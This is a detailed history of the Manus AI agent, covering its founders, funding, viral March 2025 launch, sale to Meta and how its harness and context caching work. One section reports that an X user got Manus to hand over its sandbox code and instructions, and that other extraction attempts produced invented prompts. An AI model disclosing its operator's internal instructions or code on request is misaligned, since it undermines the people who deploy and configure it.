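# Manus: how a viral AI agent grew from its 2025 launch to its sale to Meta

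## The company and the idea behind Manus, 2022 to early 2025

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks on its own. Given a sentence or two of instruction, it can research a stock, plan a trip or build a website. The entrepreneur Xiao Hong started its maker, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. Manus drew worldwide attention when Butterfly Effect released it by invitation in March 2025. That December, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for $2 billion or more. China prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and the two companies undid it. Butterfly Effect is independent again, with a reported value of $4 billion, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026).

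### Chatbots, agents and ten résumés

Manus depends on foundation models, which are large models that companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train at great cost and that other companies build products on. A foundation model for language takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or visit a website.

The video that introduced Manus showed it screening résumés as a human intern would, according to Jing, a reporter at the technology outlet TechNode. Suppose a recruiter has ten résumés in a compressed folder and wants a ranked list for an engineering post. With a plain chatbot, the recruiter opens the folder, pastes the text into the chat, reads the model's opinion of each candidate and makes the list by hand.

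With an agent, the recruiter uploads the folder and writes one instruction. The model replies with a request to unpack the folder. This request is a tool call, a single action written in a form that other software can execute. The software unpacks the folder and sends back ten file names. The model then requests the first résumé, reads it, requests the second, and so on. It may request a web search to find out what an unfamiliar certificate is worth. Finally, it writes a short program that puts names and scores into a spreadsheet, opens the result, finds an empty column, corrects the program and runs it again.

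The software that passes these requests and results back and forth is called the harness. It gives the model tools, memory and a place to work, and it controls what text the model receives at each step (the context). In Manus, the place to work is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that the harness creates in the cloud. Because the agent works there and not on the recruiter's laptop, its mistakes in the sandbox don't damage the laptop, and the recruiter can close the laptop while the agent works.

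In Feng's profile, *Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says*, Xiao said an agent is "more like a human being" than a chatbot because it acts on its surroundings, collects feedback and treats the feedback as a new prompt. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, since a chatbot that searches the web before answering also makes a tool call. The difference is mainly that in an agent, the model chooses each step based on the last result and continues until it judges the task done. Butterfly Effect added the word "general" to distinguish Manus from agents built for one kind of work, such as coding or sales.

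Butterfly Effect built the harness and the virtual computer, but not the foundation models. Days after the launch, the company's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, said on X that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that his team had trained further (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025, *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*). People in the industry dismissively call a product built on other companies' models a "wrapper". Xiao had been making such products for years and had argued to investors that there was nothing wrong with them.

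### Xiao Hong and Monica

Xiao was 33 when Manus came out. He grew up in a small town in Jiangxi province and studied software engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. There he led a student team that made campus apps, including one for choosing a major. He said his grades were "quite poor" and that he relied on classmates with more technical skill, according to ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025), which translates several of his interviews.

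Xiao's first companies made software for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. In 2015 he founded Nightingale Technology in Wuhan and released Yiban Assistant, a tool for managing WeChat. In 2019 he followed it with Weiban Assistant, for the version of WeChat that businesses use. When a rival tool closed in 2020, Weiban became the usual replacement, and the software company Minglue Technology eventually bought it. Xiao stayed at Minglue until 2022, then left to start Butterfly Effect.

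In a January 2024 interview, he admitted that he had "remained cautious" about large models in the autumn of 2022, when others were already excited. He wanted to know which products one could make with them. His answer was Monica, an extension that adds an AI assistant to the web browser, which he first conceived as a "ChatGPT for Google".

Monica took its eventual form in the spring of 2023. Xiao had noticed that the fastest-growing AI product after ChatGPT was Poe, an app for talking to models from several companies. He called Poe "essentially a shell around a big model", and told investors that a perfect shell would still be a big deal. Over the following months his team connected Monica to all the major models because users asked for them. Someone reading a web page could open Monica, pick a model, and ask it to translate or summarize the page or help with a reply.

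Xiao also saw the extension as a source of data. ChinaTalk notes that Monica asked for broad access to the browser, including permission to log keystrokes, and quotes Xiao saying that private data and "contextual information" would set the company apart from competitors. This plan may make readers uncomfortable, given that the product later grew into an agent with its own computer.

He left model training to others because he would not consider it without a much larger business, and because he expected cloud computing companies to offer customized models anyway. The figures support his first reason. Rai and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at tens of millions of dollars, while Butterfly Effect had raised a little more than ten million in total before the launch.

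### Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao

Two people joined Xiao in 2023, both through investors' introductions, by the account he gave Tencent's technology news service. ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time* (2025) summarizes that interview. (ChinaTalk has Ji arriving in late 2022; Xiao's own date seems the safer one.)

Ji Yichao, who goes by "Peak" in English, became chief scientist. The son of a physics professor and an entrepreneur, he was still in high school when he wrote Mammoth, an iPhone web browser that earned him roughly $300,000. Forbes China put him on its "30 Under 30" list in 2012 and 2013. In 2012 he founded Peak Labs with money from ZhenFund, a Chinese venture fund, and Sequoia China.

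His second product was Magi, a search engine meant to replace the usual page of ten links with direct answers. Its software continuously read the web, extracted statements about people, places and things, and stored them as a network of linked facts. In a December 2025 interview, according to a listener's notes published as *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (zhuanfeng.netlify.app, 2026), Ji said that the engineering had worked but that he had underestimated how much the established search engines gained from the data they already held. He then got early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A general model with a well-written prompt could now compete with the specialized systems that companies like his had spent years building, which is part of why he did not train a model for Manus.

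Zhang Tao took charge of product. He had been head of product at Beyond Lightyears, an AI start-up, and had spent more than eleven of his fifteen working years on consumer products. In a public conversation in July 2025, transcribed in Data Phoenix's *Manus vs OpenAI*, an interviewer asked him why Butterfly Effect sold to consumers instead of selling to businesses, which Silicon Valley considers easier. Zhang said his consumer background was perhaps "the true reason", since he and Xiao knew how to sell to consumers.

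### Early money, and an offer from ByteDance

Butterfly Effect raised just over $10 million in two rounds before Manus. ZhenFund supplied the first and, according to ChainCatcher, put in everything it had earned from Xiao's previous venture. It also joined the second, along with Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. Tencent had previously invested in Xiao's Weiban, and HSG had offered to.

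The dates of the funding rounds are less certain than the investors' names. The first round was in 2023, and the best evidence puts the second in November 2024. ChinaTalk dates the investment by Tencent and Sequoia China to 2023 and lists another round at the end of 2024, one more than Xiao counted. Pandaily's *Manus Development Team Monica Completes A New Round of Financing* reported the Tencent investment as newly complete in March 2025, after talks the year before, which fits November 2024 better than 2023.

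In early 2024, between the two funding rounds, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered about $30 million for the company, but Xiao declined, according to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Feng, who credits the story to another Chinese outlet, Leiphone, asked both companies about it and got no immediate reply, so the offer is known only from press reports. Pandaily says Xiao's side thought the price was too low. ChinaTalk adds that ByteDance planned to fold the team and its technology into Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. By the end of 2024, investors reportedly valued the company at nearly $100 million, about three times the offer, based on a browser extension and a product that had not yet been built.

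Three early backers, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, invested again in October 2026, after the company left Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The figure in the title is in Singapore dollars.

### From a browser to a hand

Monica brought in steady income, which let the team try something larger. They started with a full browser with AI built in. A small model would run on the user's machine, which is cheap and keeps data private, and would click and type on websites for the user.

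The problems Ji listed in the December 2025 interview explain a good deal about Manus. Small models were much worse than the big ones in the cloud, and there was little point in avoiding the cloud because a browser is online anyway. When the AI took over the screen, it and the user got in each other's way. A person was faster on short tasks. The AI could help with long tasks, but the user had to keep the computer awake until it finished. Few people change browsers, however good the new one is.

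Ji and his colleagues found the way out by watching non-programmers use Cursor, an editor from San Francisco in which programmers write code with an AI model. These users were not interested in the code and hardly looked at it. They told the model what they wanted, the model wrote a program that did it, and they took the result. In the résumé example, the recruiter wants a ranked list and does not care that a script produced it. The team concluded that programming was a general way to get things done on a computer, and that non-programmers were discovering this by accident through a tool built for engineers.

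Work on Manus began in October 2024 from that idea. Ji described the change as moving the browser to the cloud. Each task would get its own virtual computer, where a large model could browse, write code and run it out of the user's sight. This solved most of the AI browser's problems. The user and the AI no longer competed for the mouse, the user's laptop could sleep, several tasks could run at once, and there was no new browser to install. Outsiders gave a similar description in a panel discussion shortly after the launch, which 01.me's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025) summarizes. They said agents like Manus imitate a "geek programmer" rather than an ordinary office worker, because they write a few lines of code when that will solve a problem faster than clicking.

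Ji's story calls for some caution because he told it nine months after a very successful launch, when it was easy to see which experiments had led somewhere, and it survives only in a listener's paraphrase. The company's website describes a different turning point. In *AI shouldn't just think, it should also do*, Xiao recalls a test in which the agent took one hour to rebuild a product that had taken his team more than a month. It found the data sources, collected the data, built the website and designed the artwork. This is a founder's anecdote on a sales page, but it at least suggests what convinced the people who were there.

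Timing helped too. Three years earlier, Zhang said, OpenAI had the only model worth building on. By 2025 several laboratories sold top models, and a company that owned none of them could choose the best one for each task and switch later without months of retraining. Zhang was defending his company's position, one day after OpenAI had released a competing agent, but his point about choice is sound. The team had already practiced choosing among models through Monica, which offered many of them in one panel.

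Zhang wanted Manus to be a general agent because he thought a consumer product needs frequent use, and that only an agent for many kinds of work would get it. He had judged a number of hackathons, and at every one somebody built an AI trip planner. The planners worked, but he saw them as a commercial problem because most people travel once or twice a year, so they forget the app in between and its maker has to pay for advertising to remind them. On a visit to Silicon Valley in March 2025, he found that nearly everyone there was building agents for particular professions. Even if people use a general agent more often, it may not do each job well, and a business customer may prefer a narrow tool that does.

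The name is Latin for "hand" and comes from the motto of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *mens et manus*, "mind and hand". It also describes the role Butterfly Effect chose, which was to make the hand while AI models served as the brain. "We don't want to be another brain," Zhang said of the company.

### A Chinese team with foreign customers

Most of the people who built Manus worked in Wuhan and Beijing, but they built it for customers outside China. Xiao's explanation was that consumers abroad were more numerous and more willing to pay, while the domestic market looked "a bit more challenging". Monica's website was available in more than a dozen languages, and nothing on it suggested that the company was in China.

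Another reason Zhang gave for seeking users abroad was that Monica and then Manus relied on models from Anthropic and Google, whose terms bar customers from offering services built on them in certain countries, including China. He added that Asia had plenty of good engineers and the United States had the best models. Chinese engineers were also cheap by American standards. In March 2025 the top engineering salary in Butterfly Effect's job advertisements was 560,000 yuan, about $77,000.

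Zhang's account is slightly oversimplified. He said that the company used only Anthropic's and Google's models, but Ji had already named Alibaba's Qwen as part of Manus. He also said that Monica did not serve China, but Jing reported that a Chinese version had entered testing in February 2025. Zhang was speaking in July 2025, when the company was moving to Singapore and had good reason to present itself as global from the start. Still, Xiao's interviews and Monica itself show a preference for foreign markets well before the move, and the restrictions on American models were real. Xiao probably decided on foreign markets first, and those restrictions then made the decision hard to reverse.

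Targeting the global market was a bold choice for this group. Xiao joked that when he started the company, none of the founders had lived abroad for long and everyone's English had peaked in high school. Ji, who spent part of his childhood in Colorado, joined later. Xiao reasoned that the global market was so much bigger, it would cover the cost of learning as they went. He knew politics could interfere and saw it as something to plan around, since he could not control it.

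Butterfly Effect's legal structure spans the same mixture of places, which explains most of the confusion about when the company began. Reports give 2022, 2023 and 2024 because "Butterfly Effect" is the name of a group of related companies, and the dates belong to different companies in the group. The most careful reconstruction is Chambers' legal analysis, *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. The entry for Red Butterfly comes from a registry notice in Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025).

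| Company | Established | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan Nightingale Technology | About 2015 | Xiao's earlier business, maker of Yiban and Weiban; legally separate from Butterfly Effect |
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology Co., Ltd. | April 2022 | Its engineers developed the early version of Manus; Xiao still held 28% in early 2025 |
| Beijing Red Butterfly Technology Co., Ltd. | July 2023 | Chinese affiliate, wholly owned by Butterfly Effect (Hong Kong) Limited |
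| Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., Singapore | About 2023 | Google's app store lists it as the developer of Manus |
| Holding company in the Cayman Islands | Unknown | Press reports describe it as the vehicle for investors' money; Chambers could not verify its name |

The business dates from 2022, and the Singapore company whose name is on the product dates from 2023. Feng said that Xiao founded Butterfly Effect two months before ChatGPT appeared, which would be September 2022, five months after the Beijing registration. The dates may differ because the company existed on paper before Xiao turned it to AI. *Manus重新布局中国市场，创始人发文* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, is an outlier in dating the company to 2024. None of the known companies dates from that year, and the article may refer to the second funding round or the start of work on Manus.

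Sources differ on which company launched Manus. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) names the Beijing company, while the app store lists the one in Singapore. Engineers in China developed the product and a Singapore company offered it worldwide, an arrangement already in place two years before the headquarters moved.

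## The March 2025 launch and how it spread

Butterfly Effect released Manus on the night of 5 March 2025, Chinese time, probably close to midnight. Yicai Global's *The AI agent concept plate is up and down!* (2025) dates the release to the evening of 5 March, while the financial newswire 經濟通 reported on 6 March that the video had come out early that morning. China was 13 hours ahead of New York, so it was 5 March in the United States either way, and VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Manus* gives that date for the announcement on X. Writers who date the launch to 6 March, as ChinaTalk does, are using Beijing time.

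The release consisted of a website, a post on X and a video of about four minutes. Using Manus required an invitation code, which at first only a handful of developers and influencers had. Most people who formed an opinion in the first week therefore based it on the video or on what those few people posted.

### Ji's video

Ji Yichao presented the video in English. He called Manus "the first general AI agent" and "potentially a glimpse into AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He said other AI "stops at generating ideas", while Manus delivers results. He then gave Manus three tasks.

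In the first task, Manus screened a folder of résumés. It returned a ranking along with the criteria it had used, and the user could add more résumés while it worked. In the second, Manus searched for property in New York, rated nearby schools and worked out what the buyer could afford, according to Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025). It wrote a short program to check the listings against the budget, according to Jiemian's *Manus* (2025). In the third, Manus fetched financial data on several stocks, calculated how closely their prices moved together, and built a website to display the result.

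Each job produced something viewers could see, which suited a short film. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters* that the jobs also fell in hiring, housing and finance, three areas that American law regulates heavily. More than 15 American states were then considering laws that might require a company to write an impact assessment before using an agent in these ways. Ball thought this kind of pressure was one reason no American start-up had made the product first.

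Ji also said that the team had been building quietly for a year. Work on Manus had begun only in October 2024, so that year presumably includes work on the abandoned AI browser. He said that Manus ran on several models and promised to release some of the team's own versions openly later in 2025. A chart on the website showed Manus beating OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

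### From Weibo to X

Manus first drew attention in China. Several technology influencers with early access posted their impressions overnight, and on 6 March Manus was trending on Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of X. So many people visited the official website that it crashed, according to Nikkei Asia's *The next DeepSeek?*. The most widely read Manus topic on Weibo was about Xiao Hong, a Chinese founder born after 1990. Global Times' *'Another DeepSeek moment'?* (2025) reported 27.8 million reads for it shortly after midnight on 7 March, and Global Times' *China's latest AI agent Manus captures global attention following DeepSeek buzz* (2025) reported over 58 million by late that afternoon. On Rednote, a Chinese app for sharing photos and tips, a topic asking why Manus had gone viral overnight drew 8.15 million views, according to the marketing publication Dao Insights. These numbers count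 views of every post under a topic, so one person scrolling through a feed may account for many of them.

On 6 March, investors bought shares in Chinese companies with any connection to AI agents. Lifang Holdings rose by its daily limit of 30%, and several other companies reached their limits of 20%. Manus was one of several causes. Alibaba released an open reasoning model the same day, and Premier Li Qiang had promised more support for advanced technology in his annual report on 5 March.

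Manus started more slowly abroad. On the morning of Friday 7 March, Nikkei Asia described the reception outside China as "lukewarm". The video had about 28,000 views on YouTube, and X had suspended the company's account for breaking an unspecified rule.

An unrelated video helped draw attention to Manus. On 7 March a widely shared post on X appeared to show Manus racing through many tasks on a desktop at once. Colville reports in *China Chatbot 16*, a China Media Project newsletter, that Ji later confirmed the video was fake. VentureBeat attributed Western discussion of Manus to reports on X that people were using it to run up to 50 social media accounts at a time, and it treated those reports as true. The two stories may well go back to the same video, in which case some of the early excitement in the West was about something Manus had not done.

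The posts that people still quote appeared on 8 March. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, wrote that Manus was "worth the hype". He had asked it for a professional analysis of Tesla's stock and judged that it did two weeks of work in about an hour. The investor Andrew Wilkinson gave it a compressed folder of 20 applications for a chief executive's job, much as Ji had done in the video, and wrote that he felt he had "time travelled six months into the future". The AI news site Maginative reproduced both posts, along with one from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Delangue had been chatting with Ji, who was a Hugging Face user.

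Delangue's colleague Victor Mustar, head of product at Hugging Face, called Manus "the most impressive AI tool I've ever tried" in a post quoted by AFP's *Debut of Manus AI digital assistant from China causes stir*. MIT Technology Review's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus* names Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey as another admirer.

Das and Wilkinson had used the product and said what they had asked it to do, so their posts are better evidence than any view count. But they wrote after a few hours with a rare new product and had little time to check its results. The same weekend, TechCrunch reporter Kyle Wiggers described several simple tasks that Manus had failed.

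Published counts of the video's audience range from 200,000 to over a million, largely because they date from different times. *New Chinese AI agent Manus sparks industry buzz* (Luu, 2025) gives over 200,000 views on X "shortly after its release", and Bamboo Works' *Butterfly Effect launched its autonomous agent Manus* gives the same number for the first 24 hours. Global Times reported more than 370,000 after 20 hours, which is hard to reconcile with the Bamboo Works figure unless the lower number was an earlier count that writers kept repeating. Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year*, a later business profile, gives the largest figure, over a million, but no date or platform. The Global Times figure is the most useful because it has both. It is a respectable audience for an unknown company, but far smaller than the Weibo numbers.

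On Monday 10 March, Axios reported that Manus was alarming some American observers who feared that China was catching up in AI. Luiza Jarovsky, a privacy expert quoted by Axios, raised the more practical questions of where the servers were and whether any user data went to China. Bamboo Works had written that the American technology press and regulators had largely ignored the launch, but that was out of date by the time of the Axios report.

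### "The next DeepSeek"

Journalists compared Manus with DeepSeek from the first day. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI laboratory whose R1 model had shaken Silicon Valley in January 2025 by competing with leading American models, while DeepSeek said it had spent far less than its rivals. *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek* (Cheng, 2025), published by the state newspaper China Daily on the evening of 6 March, reported that many people were calling Manus "the second disruptor after DeepSeek".

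The Chinese and foreign press then amplified each other's coverage. Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese media were calling Manus the next DeepSeek, and used the phrase in its own headline. Hours later, Global Times cited that headline as a sign of global attention. Colville points out that the early English reports in Global Times and the South China Morning Post relied on the company's view and like counts, and that neither newspaper had tried the product.

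Colville also cites official newspapers that were more cautious. Beijing Daily wrote that experts had agreed early on that DeepSeek mattered, but that Chinese engineers and investors disagreed about Manus. On 10 March, Science and Technology Daily urged readers to look at Manus's popularity "objectively and rationally".

The state broadcaster CCTV covered Manus on its website on 6 March but did not show it on television until later that month. *Beijing boosts AI startup Manus, as China looks for the next DeepSeek*, by Baptista, reports that CCTV then published a video on how the agent differed from DeepSeek's chatbot. The same day, Beijing's city government announced that the Chinese version of Monica had completed the registration that generative AI apps need in China. Baptista saw a strategy of boosting Chinese companies after they had won recognition overseas, as the government had done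 with DeepSeek. The television coverage came well after the praise on X, which fits that interpretation.

The comparison to DeepSeek was a poor description of Butterfly Effect. DeepSeek trained its own models, published papers about them and let anyone download the models. Butterfly Effect built on other companies' models, and Rai and colleagues noted that it released no detailed papers, code or model weights with Manus. Ball wrote that nearly every AI policy researcher he knew had heard of DeepSeek well before its models went viral, but that almost none had heard of Manus or Monica.

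Ball thought the comparison undersold Manus in one respect, though. In his opinion, DeepSeek's models had at best matched their American rivals, while Manus was better than the American computer-using agents he had tried. He credited this to product work, because he thought the models were already good enough and Butterfly Effect was the first company he knew of to show it with a public product. Ball called this "technology diffusion", meaning the slow, unglamorous work of turning an existing invention into something useful. His reading has held up better than the headlines, since Manus, which newspapers had presented as a Chinese breakthrough, ran partly on Claude, an American model.

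### Invitation codes and the waiting list

Anyone who wanted to try Manus had to apply and wait for an invitation code. The week after the launch, MIT Technology Review reported that under 1% of the people on the waiting list had received one. Nobody outside the company knew how long the list was, but Manus's channel on the chat platform Discord had more than 186,000 members.

Butterfly Effect later said the list had reached two million people, which Sacra dates to a week after the video. If that is right, fewer than 20,000 people had codes from the list at the time, and the Discord channel had at least nine times that many members. The two million figure comes from the company, and joining was free, so it is better evidence of curiosity than of how many people would have used or paid for Manus.

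Zhang Tao, the head of product, explained the shortage on social media on 6 March, writing that the team had "completely underestimated everyone's enthusiasm". He said it had meant the release as a progress update and had set up only enough servers for a demonstration. An employee told the Chinese outlet TMTpost that attackers were also trying to break through the registration page. Even for users with a code, only a third of prompts were succeeding, according to a report in The Beijing News cited by Colville. Bork writes in *Cannibalizing AI competitors?* that Chinese reporters who went to the Wuhan office found it locked, with a sign asking them not to disturb the developers.

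Many people suspected that the company was deliberately limiting access to Manus to generate hype. Nikkei Asia reported that some critics dismissed the episode as a "marketing frenzy". Zhang replied that Butterfly Effect had never spent anything on marketing, had never sold invitation codes, and was limiting invitations only because it was short of servers.

The estimated cost of running Manus supports what Zhang said about the servers. An agent costs much more to run than a chatbot because every task needs a virtual computer and many calls to a model. Jiemian mentions an estimate of $2 per task. At that price, Butterfly Effect, a company of a few dozen people, could not have let everyone in. One free task for each of the two million people on the list would have cost $4 million, well over a third of the money the company had raised before the launch.

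His point about marketing is weaker, because although Butterfly Effect may not have bought advertisements, it made a polished film in English and gave early access to YouTubers and influencers on X. ChinaTalk compared this to a Silicon Valley start-up's press campaign. The company also gave 500 access codes to Rowan Cheung, who runs the AI newsletter The Rundown, and he handed them out to his readers. Cheung had already announced that "China's second DeepSeek moment is here". One critic on X, a self-described DeepSeek fan, called Manus "a product devilishly optimized for influencers" and said it was good at trip plans and tip lists but poor at coding.

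The shortage was real, but the company still chose who got access. Giving codes to people with large audiences advertised Manus and required only computing time from the company. The video announcing "the first general AI agent" was probably also meant as more than a progress update.

The shortage led people to resell codes, and the asking price became the most repeated detail of the launch. CCTV's website, quoted by Global Times, found codes on a Chinese second-hand marketplace for 999 to 50,000 yuan (about $137 to $6,900). There were few sellers, and some refused to bargain. Dao Insights reported a range of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and ChinaTalk reported 50,000 to 100,000. *China's AI agent Manus gains traction amid growing demand for autonomous AI* (Jing, 2025) also gives 100,000 yuan as the highest price.

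These ranges are all asking prices, which vary between sellers and change by the hour, so they can all be true. Cheng wrote that people "resold" codes for nearly 100,000 yuan, and Jing used the same word, but neither identifies a buyer, and no other report documents a completed sale at any price. ChinaTalk doubted that anyone had paid that much. Sellers could ask any price for a code, and Cheung was giving his away. In May, when Butterfly Effect dropped the codes and opened registration, The Standard's *Chinese AI agent Manus opens registration for free* still reported that one had been "priced as high as 100,000 yuan".

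### Was it the first general AI agent?

Other people soon exaggerated the company's claim. Dao Insights found Manus described as the world's "first AGI", which Ji had not said. His actual claim was also bold, because several companies and volunteers had already released agents that could do more than one kind of work.

| Agent | Released | What it could work with | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
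| AutoGPT | March 2023 | Web pages, files and code | Anyone able to install it and pay for OpenAI's models |
| Computer Use (Anthropic) | October 2024 | A whole desktop, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | Software developers |
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | A web browser in the cloud | American subscribers to a $200-a-month plan |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Web searches and documents, ending in a written report | ChatGPT subscribers on the $200-a-month plan |
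| Manus | March 2025 | A browser, files and code on one virtual computer | People with an invitation code |

AutoGPT alone disproves the claim as Ji worded it. It was a free program that took any goal a user typed in, used a model to split it into steps, and tried to carry them out in order. That is a general AI agent by any ordinary definition. It rarely finished anything difficult because, according to Ball, the models of the time were not capable enough. An industry expert in Shanghai also told Jiemian that the technical barrier was low and that ideas like this had been around since AutoGPT.

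The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI worked better, but each lacked something. Operator could fill in a form on a website but had no coding environment for analyzing a spreadsheet it found there. Deep Research wrote good reports but could not book train tickets. Computer Use could in principle do anything a person does at a screen, but it was a component for developers, who had to supply the computer and the software around it.

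Manus combined these abilities in one product. Das described it on X as the sum of Deep Research, Operator, Computer Use, the website builder Lovable and a memory, which is a fair summary of what was new. A user with no technical skill could type one request, and Manus would do the browsing and programming needed to return a finished file or a working website. One early tester told Jiemian that nothing in the technology was particularly new but that "the way it's put together is flawless", though others who tried it would have disagreed that it was flawless.

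Manus has a weaker case on public access. Ball wrote that until its launch nobody he knew of had shown publicly what existing models could do in such a product, and in that sense it was a first. But in March 2025 an American could buy a month of Operator for $200, while nearly everyone who wanted Manus was on a waiting list. Manus opened to the general public only in May. At most, Ji can claim that Manus was probably the first consumer agent to combine browsing, programming and work with files well enough that strangers recommended it.

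Xiao returned to the question in September 2026, while promoting a newer product called Cue. He wrote on the Chinese social network Jike that the world had no products like Codex or Claude Cowork when his team made Manus, according to Bianews' *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026). He is right about both products, which came out after Manus launched in March 2025. OpenAI released its Codex coding agent in April and May 2025 (its 2021 model of the same name completed code but did not act on its own). Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026.

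Xiao did not mention Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in late February 2025, about a week before Manus, and later used as the basis for Cowork. Claude Code was an agent for programmers, so it does not contradict him, but it shows how close the laboratories already were. The Manus team seems to have known this, since its members told Jiemian in March 2025 that they had a head start of about three months. OpenAI released its own general agent in July.

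## How Manus carried out a task

Manus worked through a task in a loop of tool calls, about 50 on average by Ji Yichao's count. Before each call, the model had to process the whole record of the task so far. This made long tasks slow and expensive, and the model could stray from the user's request. Much of the engineering work on Manus in 2025 addressed these problems.

### From prompt to finished file

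Suppose a user asks how closely the share prices of three chipmakers moved together over the past year, and wants the answer as a web page with a chart. The steps in this invented example follow the instructions and tool list for Manus that a programmer posted on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name jlia0.

A task began with a fresh virtual computer. Butterfly Effect got these machines from E2B, a company that runs them for AI agents, according to Tizkova's *How Manus uses E2B to provide agents with virtual computers*, an article on E2B's own website. Each had Ubuntu (a common version of Linux), a web browser, the programming language Python and an internet connection. The agent had administrator rights, so it could add whatever else it needed. heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search, Ubuntu sandbox* (2025) describes a test in which Manus installed missing software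 and tried out its own code.

Next, a planner breaks the request into numbered steps, such as getting the prices, calculating the correlations, building the page and publishing it. Other components add task-specific advice and documentation for data services that Butterfly Effect pays for. All this goes into the context, along with the user's message, the general instructions and the tool descriptions. The executor, the agent that does the work, sends the user a brief acknowledgement and writes a checklist to a file called todo.md.

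The harness then starts the loop by sending the whole context to the model, which must reply with exactly one tool call rather than ordinary text. The model might call a tool to save a short Python program that downloads the prices. The harness saves the program on the virtual computer, adds the call and its result to the end of the context, and sends the longer context to the model. The model then calls a tool to run the program.

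The program saves a year of prices to a file instead of printing them, which keeps hundreds of numbers out of the context. It might fail because a column name is wrong. The error message then enters the context like any other result, and the model corrects the line in its next call. Once the calculation works, the model writes the page, opens it in the browser to check it, and publishes it. It then sends the user the link and the files and calls a tool named "idle", which ends the loop.

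The team seems to have added several of the rules to correct mistakes it had seen. The model had to do arithmetic with a program, never "mentally". It could not cite search-result snippets and had to open the pages themselves. Unless the user asked for something else, a written report had to be several thousand words long, and the final version had to be longer than all its drafts combined. That rule probably accounts for any long-windedness in Manus's reports.

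### The March disclosure and Ji's reply

The instructions became public within days of the launch. An X user called Jian asked Manus for the code running in its sandbox, which it supplied, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). Jian, who is probably also jlia0, reported that Manus appeared to run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, a free program that lets a model operate a web browser.

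| Kind of tool | Number | What the model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 12 | Open pages, click, type, scroll and run code in a page |
| Files | 5 | Read, write, edit and search files |
| Command line | 5 | Run programs, read their output, answer their prompts and stop them |
| Publishing | 3 | Share a running program temporarily, or put a website or page online |
| Messages | 2 | Send the user an update, or ask a question and wait |
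| Web search | 1 | Search with a few keywords |
| Idle | 1 | End the task |

Most of these are things anyone does at a computer, though Sacra's later description, "29 3rd-party integrations & tools", makes them sound more exotic. None is specific to résumés, property or stocks, the subjects of the launch video. Manus could handle such different jobs because the model combined a few basic actions and wrote programs for the rest.

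Ji confirmed the basic design on X. He said the sandbox code was only lightly disguised and only received commands from the agents. Users communicated only with the executor, which had no access to the inner workings of the planner or the component that supplied advice. This separation kept each agent's context short. Ji said it was also why people who tried to trick Manus into revealing its instructions usually got made-up ones.

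He also said that at launch Manus used the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside the team's versions of Qwen, and that the team was testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is unclear from The Decoder's account of his reply which model did which job.

If most extracted instructions are invented, the ones on GitHub need checking too. One commenter there asked for a source, because nobody could otherwise tell whether the text was fabricated. Later, in July 2025, Ji described the same kind of loop, the todo.md file, and tool names that begin with "browser_" and "shell_", as they do in the published list. The tool list and the main instructions are therefore probably genuine. Some of the accompanying files, such as a general guide to writing prompts, read more like text the model composed on request.

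### The cost of rereading

Since Ji's team relied mainly on other companies' models, it concentrated on deciding what text those models received at each step, which Ji (2025) calls "context engineering" in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. By July the team had rebuilt the harness four times, mostly by trial and error. The essay describes six methods the team kept. It gives almost no measurements of how much each one helped, so it is best read as advice from people who ran the system every day.

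Ji emphasized the KV-cache (key-value cache) most. As a language model processes text, it calculates intermediate values for each token, and the cache stores them for use in processing later tokens. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can load the stored values and calculate only the rest. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, because each token's values depend on all the text before it.

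Caching matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents' input is so much longer than their output. Ji put Manus's ratio of input to output tokens at about 100 to 1. With Claude Sonnet, a million input tokens cost $3, or $0.30 if cached.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the context starts at 5,000 tokens, each action and its result together add 1,000, and the task takes 50 steps.

| Step | Tokens the model reads | Of these, in the cache | Cost without a cache | Cost with a cache |
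|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 2 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1.8 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 25 | 29,000 | 28,000 | 8.7 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 50 | 54,000 | 53,000 | 16.2 cents | 1.9 cents |
| All 50 steps | 1,475,000 | 1,421,000 | $4.43 | $0.59 |

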